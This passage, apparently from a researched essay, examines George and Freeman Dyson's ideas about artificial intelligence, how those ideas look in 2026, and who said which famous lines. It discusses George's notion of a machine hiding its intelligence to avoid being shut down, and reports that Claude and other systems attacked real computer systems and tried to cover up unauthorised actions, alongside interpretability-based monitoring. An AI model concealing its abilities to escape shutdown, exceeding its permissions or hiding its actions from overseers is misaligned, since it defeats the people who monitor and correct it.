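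The loophole is sound, but George's conclusion needs another step, because someone can prove one fact about a system without understanding all of it. Suppose a neural network proposes chess moves and a short, separate program rejects every illegal one. Anyone who can read the short program can prove that the combined system never plays an illegal move, without knowing how the network chooses. But nobody has defined "good" as exactly as "legal". George may therefore be right that nobody will prove an AI good, mainly because that definition is missing and only partly because the machine is complex.

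### Control without a controller

George also uses the traffic map, which a company builds from drivers' reports, to show how control can pass to a system that nobody runs. Drivers switch to the road that the map shows is faster, the extra traffic slows that road, and the map changes, so the map is soon directing the traffic it was meant to record. George writes that the system contains no controlling model except the system itself.

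To illustrate his point, suppose 3,000 drivers choose between two roads. The main road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars, and the side road takes 15 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. Drivers keep switching until the two journeys take the same time. This happens at 27.5 minutes, with 1,750 cars on the main road and 1,250 on the side road, although nobody chose those numbers.

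But the company can change them. If it adds five minutes to the time displayed for the main road, drivers will switch roads until each has 1,500 cars, and the 250 who switch won't know why. The company controls the rule that directs all the cars, even though it doesn't direct each one individually. George's example shows only that control can work without a central plan, not that nobody has control.

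George Dyson makes the stronger claim in "Childhood's End" that now "No one is at the controls." Programmers once controlled machines by writing their instructions, he says, but then machines began to supply instructions to other machines. In his account, a search engine that began as a map of human knowledge has become human knowledge, and a successful social network is no longer a model of people's relationships but the relationships themselves. But he later writes that "new gatekeepers" rule a growing part of the world by controlling the flow of information. Both statements can be true only if the gatekeepers have power over everyone else but not over their own systems, and he doesn't show that they have lost control of those systems.

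George Dyson's *Analogia* describes four epochs, which The Marginalian quotes in *Trees, Whales, and Our Digital Future*. In the first, people made tools by hand. In the second, machines made machines. In the third, digital codes began to copy themselves, and in the fourth, machines and nature took each other's side. Humans are now "still in the loop but no longer in control". George writes that people blame "the algorithm" without realizing that no identifiable algorithm is in control any more. He compares the belief that we can program AI to do our bidding with the belief that certain people could speak to God.

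### An intelligence that does not reveal itself

In his talk at the September 2018 meeting, George Dyson said that the Turing test was backwards. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether it could pass for a person in conversation. George's test was whether the machine was "intelligent enough not to reveal its intelligence". He introduced this with a story about a Scottish mathematician who used game theory to prove that, if there is a God, the payoff is higher if God stays hidden. George had ended his 2015 answer with the same thought about AI. In 2005 he gave a practical reason for a machine to stay hidden, which was that announcing itself might start a movement to shut it down.

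The objection is that no observation could be evidence against the existence of such a machine. Suppose someone puts the odds that a hidden intelligence exists at 1 to 99. A perfectly discreet machine would be as silent as an internet with no intelligence in it, so silence leaves the odds at 1 to 99. If an intelligent machine had an even chance of revealing itself by now, silence would lower the odds to 1 to 198. George told the meeting that lack of proof is not proof of non-existence, which is true but gives no reason to believe that the machine exists.

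The 2005 essay listed possible signs: an unusual accumulation of wealth, an endless demand for information and storage, attempts to secure an uninterrupted power supply, and above all a circle of cheerful, well-fed people around the machine. Any successful technology company might show all of these signs for ordinary commercial reasons. George called the idea a "non-testable hypothesis, for now".

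The art historian Caroline Jones asked him whether, by faith, he meant that people should trust AI to be benign. "No," he answered. His faith was that real AI exists, and he described himself as "more suspicious than Norbert Wiener".

### The two positions in 2026

Freeman's premise that artificial intelligence had failed is now false. Neural networks on digital chips have solved major open problems in mathematics, including one from quantum field theory, the field in which he made his name. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that OpenAI's proof passed their committee's tests. The proof establishes that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In a statement earlier in November 2026, Douglas and colleagues said that a large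 language model, the type of neural network behind chatbots, had produced the proof. They also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the proof rests.

This removes Freeman's evidence that digital machines were the wrong approach, though the brain may still be analog. It doesn't settle whether the machines think in his sense, which he never defined. He could have accepted the proof and still held that the machine was only calculating. But he could no longer say that researchers must understand the brain before they can match what it does, because they built these systems without that understanding, as George's loophole allows.

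George's own prediction has done less well. In 2015 he suspected that digital computers might eventually think, but only "by growing up to become analog computers, first". In 2019 he described most neural networks as digital simulations of real ones. If that description is right, simulations have now done work he expected from analog machines. He could call today's networks analog because their abilities lie in connections, not lines of code, but then his prediction would no longer be about a different kind of computer. These texts all predate ChatGPT, so none gives his view of today's chatbots.

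The third law has held up better, at least in its claim that intelligent systems are hard to understand. For years, a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. This has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. These changes don't prove that a complete explanation is impossible, and Lindsey also gives the urgency of present-day safety problems as a reason.

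The third law leaves out partial understanding, which has turned out to be useful. Anthropic's researchers can translate some of a model's internal activity into words, and the company uses such tools in monitoring, although they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence. One tool measures how small changes in the numbers inside a network would affect its later output. It averages these effects over many pieces of text and uses the result to identify the concepts the network is representing. For example, a model asked how many legs a web-spinning animal has might represent "spider" without writing the word. Some of the text adds noise to the average, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the internal activity into clusters, measured each one separately and gave little weight to poor clusters. Their version picked out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning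 more reliably.

The Yang–Mills proof also bears on George's claim about provably good AI. A computer can check the proof without anyone knowing how the model found it. Douglas and colleagues write that the hard question was whether the model had proved the theorem that was announced. OpenAI's first formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests. Stating exactly what to prove took expert work even in mathematics, and defining "good" is much harder than stating a theorem in physics.

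Researchers can also test a narrower form of George's idea about concealment by checking whether a known model hides what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives people less to read when they look for concealment, though it isn't concealment in itself. These findings are closer to the loophole, because the makers can build the models without being able to say in advance everything the models will do. They don't resemble the traffic map, because the models have known makers who train them, monitor them and investigate when something goes wrong.

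## Claims and sayings with confused authorship

Both Dysons have used the maxim that in 2019 George called the third law, so it is the hardest saying to attribute. George Dyson seems to have published it first, in 1997. Freeman Dyson apparently said much the same thing in London five years later, but he took it to mean that the inventor Ray Kurzweil would fail to build an intelligent machine.

### The wording of the third law

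The evidence for the 1997 date is a student paper about *Darwin Among the Machines*, which Manvar and Zafuta wrote for a course at the University of California, Davis. In *Global Intelligence* (2011), they report that George found a "central paradox of artificial intelligence": systems that people can understand "are not complicated enough to behave intelligently", while any that do show intelligence are too complicated for people to understand.

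The students give no page number, but their source is almost certainly the 1997 book. Their whole paper is about it, and they dated the paper November 2011, before George published *Turing's Cathedral*, which contains a similar sentence. They also quote the sentence with "systems", while the later book has "any system".

Manvar and Zafuta are less reliable about who said what within the book. They present the remark about neurons needing no intelligence as George's, although he was quoting Barricelli. George could therefore have taken the paradox from someone else too, but the wording is probably his own. In the passage from the 2012 book quoted in Goodreads' *Turing's Cathedral Quotes*, he states it in his own voice and then credits Turing with a different idea. In "The Third Law" he names a source for each of the first two laws but none for the third.

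| Year | Where | Speaker or writer | Name for the maxim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | *Darwin Among the Machines*, according to Manvar and Zafuta | George | "central paradox of artificial intelligence" | Intelligence can emerge from systems that nobody fully understands |
| 2002 | Panel in London, according to Cory Doctorow's notes | Freeman | None | Kurzweil won't build an intelligent machine |
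| 2012 | *Turing's Cathedral* | George | "The paradox of artificial intelligence" | Let intelligence evolve, as Turing suggested |
| 2019 | "The Third Law" | George | The third law | People can build an intelligent machine without understanding it |

### The London panel of June 2002

On 9 June 2002, Freeman and George spoke on the same panel at Extreme Computing, a one-day festival for computer enthusiasts at Camden Town Hall. The other speaker was Tom Standage, a journalist who had just written a book about the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine that was a trick. Pat Cadigan asked the questions. The writer Cory Doctorow took notes in the audience and posted them on Boing Boing as *Dyson, Standage and Cadigan on science (fiction) at Inappropriate Technology*. The headline has both "George" and "Freeman" before the surname.

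In these notes, Freeman gives both halves of the maxim and adds, "which is why Kurzweil won't build an intelligent machine". Kurzweil was known for predicting that computers would soon match human intelligence.

Freeman's conclusion also assumes that people can build only what they understand. George rejected that assumption in 2019 when he described the loophole in the third law. Doctorow had already made the same objection in his notes, adding that Kurzweil wanted to evolve machines he couldn't understand.

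Karlin Lillington covered the festival for The Irish Times in *Linking chips, circuits and wild imaginations*, which can be used to check some of the notes. Both accounts, in nearly the same words, report Freeman saying that biotechnology was already doing much of what nanotechnology had promised, and doing it better. The accounts of George's remarks match less closely. Doctorow has him seeing a "slim possibility" of reviving his father's Project Orion. Lillington also reports that he wanted the spaceship to wait in deep space under international control and push dangerous asteroids off course.

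Where the two accounts overlap, Doctorow named the right speaker and kept the main point, but he shortened what people said and lost some of the context. He also mixed in jokes, a friend's story idea about sea monsters, and his own arguments with Standage. His notes are decent evidence that Freeman used the maxim but poor evidence of his exact words. Lillington mentions neither the maxim nor Kurzweil, but this is only weak evidence against Doctorow's account, because she covered a whole festival in one short article.

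Doctorow could still have attributed this remark to the wrong Dyson, but that is unlikely because the remark's conclusion fits Freeman's doubts about thinking machines and not George's hopes for networks. Freeman may have been repeating a line from his son's book. But George could also have first heard the idea from his father, and publication dates can't show which of them said it first in private.

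### "Information is cheap, meaning is expensive"

George said this in *Information Is Cheap, Meaning Is Expensive*, a 2011 interview with Martin Eiermann for the magazine The European. He returned to his 2005 account of why search engines work, this time stressing that computing power is cheap but people have to spend their own "precious time" asking the questions. He concluded that only human beings can say where the meaning is.

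Freeman made a similar remark to George's in May 2014, when he told The Irish Times that people were "drowning in digital data" and that understanding was "getting more expensive". Freeman hoped that analog computing would extract understanding from the data, while George thought the meaning had to come from people. George's remark came first, but nothing shows that Freeman borrowed it. The complaint was common enough that both men could have arrived at it separately.

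The interview itself is easy to credit to the wrong man because a blog called Verbum Logos, which copied it in full in October 2011, names the speaker only as "Dyson". Cultural Daily's *George Dyson: Information Is Cheap, Meaning Is Expensive* (2011) gives his full name, but the text breaks off before he explains the phrase and refers readers to the original magazine.

The speaker's remarks show that he is George. He calls himself "the child of a physicist" and a historian of science, and mentions the years he spent building kayaks. Freeman was a physicist, but his own father was a composer. The speaker also worries that people will lose their intelligence by relying on computers. George had said this for years, first in an interview for Salon's *Will the Net spawn intelligent life?* (1997) and again in a speech at Wake Forest University, *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (Dyson, 2000).

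### Words that belong to neither Dyson

George often quotes other people, and readers sometimes credit him with their words. Eiermann began the interview by telling George that he had called a computer "a simple mind having a will but capable of only two ideas". George answered that the line came from an illustration of a circuit that Lewis Fry Richardson drew in 1930.

George Dyson's book *Darwin Among the Machines* shares its title with an essay by Samuel Butler. According to Times Higher Education's *Perfection in grenade throwing* (1998), Butler was a sheep farmer in New Zealand when he published the essay under a pseudonym in 1863. A quotation from "Darwin Among the Machines" may therefore be Butler's, from more than a century before George's book. For example, Salon quotes Butler's warning that "the machines are gaining ground upon us".

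George didn't choose the subtitle either. He told his audience at Wake Forest that the publishers had wanted *The Future of Global Intelligence*, because the future sells better than history. He objected that the book was a history, and they settled on *The Evolution of Global Intelligence*.

One of George's hosts at Google, whom he doesn't name, said the company was scanning books "to be read by an AI." Near the end of his 2005 essay, George also quotes an unnamed friend's description of Google's offices as a good place for the devil to hide, with golden retrievers running through the lawn sprinklers. The essay's last sentence, about machines overtaking people so smoothly that only "a fool or a prophet" would complain, is a quotation from the science fiction writer Simon Ings, not George's own prediction.

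Writers can also fail to credit Ashby and von Neumann for the first two laws of artificial intelligence. The blog post *George Dyson on three laws of artificial intelligence* names both men because it copies George's text, but a shorter quotation might not. Salon's reviewer credited the idea behind the second law, that only a complex system can fully describe itself, to "Dyson" alone. George had contributed to the confusion by 2012. In a passage from *Turing's Cathedral* quoted on Goodreads, he writes that complex networks "constitute their own simplest behavioral descriptions" and mentions von Neumann only afterwards, for a different point.

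Lists of quotations make this worse. Goodreads' *Darwin Among the Machines Quotes* includes the statement that a machine expected to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent", with only the book's title under it. The idea is Turing's, as George told The European. The same list includes Freeman's joke that university professors are parasites feeding on the living while professors at the Institute feed on the dead. The quotation begins "My father observed", and without those words the joke would appear to be George's.

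### Freeman's theory in George's book

George's book also contains a theory of Freeman's. In *Origins of Life* (1985), Freeman proposed that life began twice, once with creatures that had a metabolism (they could take in material and energy to keep themselves going) but could not copy themselves exactly, and once with creatures that could copy themselves exactly but had no metabolism. He proposed that the two kinds later combined.

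Freeman argued that two unlikely events are easier to believe if they happened separately. If each kind of creature has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in any given year, both will appear in the same year only about once in a trillion years. But if the first to appear survives until the other arrives, the average wait for both is about a million and a half years.

In his 1997 excerpts on Edge, George credits this theory to his father and adds his own comparison with computers, in which electronic hardware supplies the metabolism and software does the copying. But after introducing "Freeman J. Dyson", he writes that "Dyson" spent twenty years developing a mathematical model of the process. Because George Dyson's name is at the top of the text, a reader who starts in the middle will probably think George built the model.

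Manvar and Zafuta attribute the whole theory to the wrong Dyson. They write that "Dyson" believes life came from a partnership between metabolism and copying, and they mean George, but this was his father Freeman's view.

### How often people confuse them

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often the two are confused. Of eighteen web pages that attribute George's books, essays or sayings, sixteen name George, the Verbum Logos blog gives only "Dyson", and Doctorow's notes name Freeman. None credits one of George's books to Freeman. Doctorow's attribution may not be an error, since Freeman probably did use the maxim quoted in the notes.

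These numbers can't give an error rate, mainly because most of the pages came from searches that included George's name. Suppose 900 pages credit a book to George and 100 wrongly credit it to Freeman. A search for the title and "George Dyson" will return mostly the 900 correct pages, so it will find few mistakes however many there are.

The sample of eighteen pages is also too small. If 15% of all such pages were wrong, eighteen random ones would still all be right about one time in twenty. The eighteen are mostly reviews, blog posts and quotation lists, with no citations from research papers, so they don't show how often scholars make the mistake. It would be fairer to choose a list of titles and quotations in advance and search for them without either first name.

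The result also depends on what counts as a mistake. Manvar and Zafuta are among the sixteen because they name the book's author correctly, but they credit George with his father's theory. The clearest error in the other direction is in a Psybertron blog post, outside the sample, that credits George's essay "Turing's Cathedral" to Freeman. Since the errors go both ways, Freeman's greater fame can't fully explain them.

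The confusion probably comes mainly from the use of the surname alone. Salon's review introduces George by his full name and then almost always calls him "Dyson", but in the middle it turns to Freeman and the "Dyson sphere", a shell that an advanced civilization might build around its sun. Doctorow mostly uses first names, but once writes "Dyson" for Freeman, right after a remark by George.

The two men also appeared together, in London in 2002 and at the Possible Minds conference in 2018, and published on the same website. At the London panel, George was promoting his history of Project Orion, a spaceship project Freeman had worked on, so a quotation about the spaceship could come from either man.

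In his 2000 essay for Wired, Bill Joy quoted both George's suspicion that nature is on the side of the machines and Freeman's remarks on the attraction of nuclear weapons. Joy gave each man's full name, but anyone who later copied a line with only the surname would have left readers unsure which Dyson said it.
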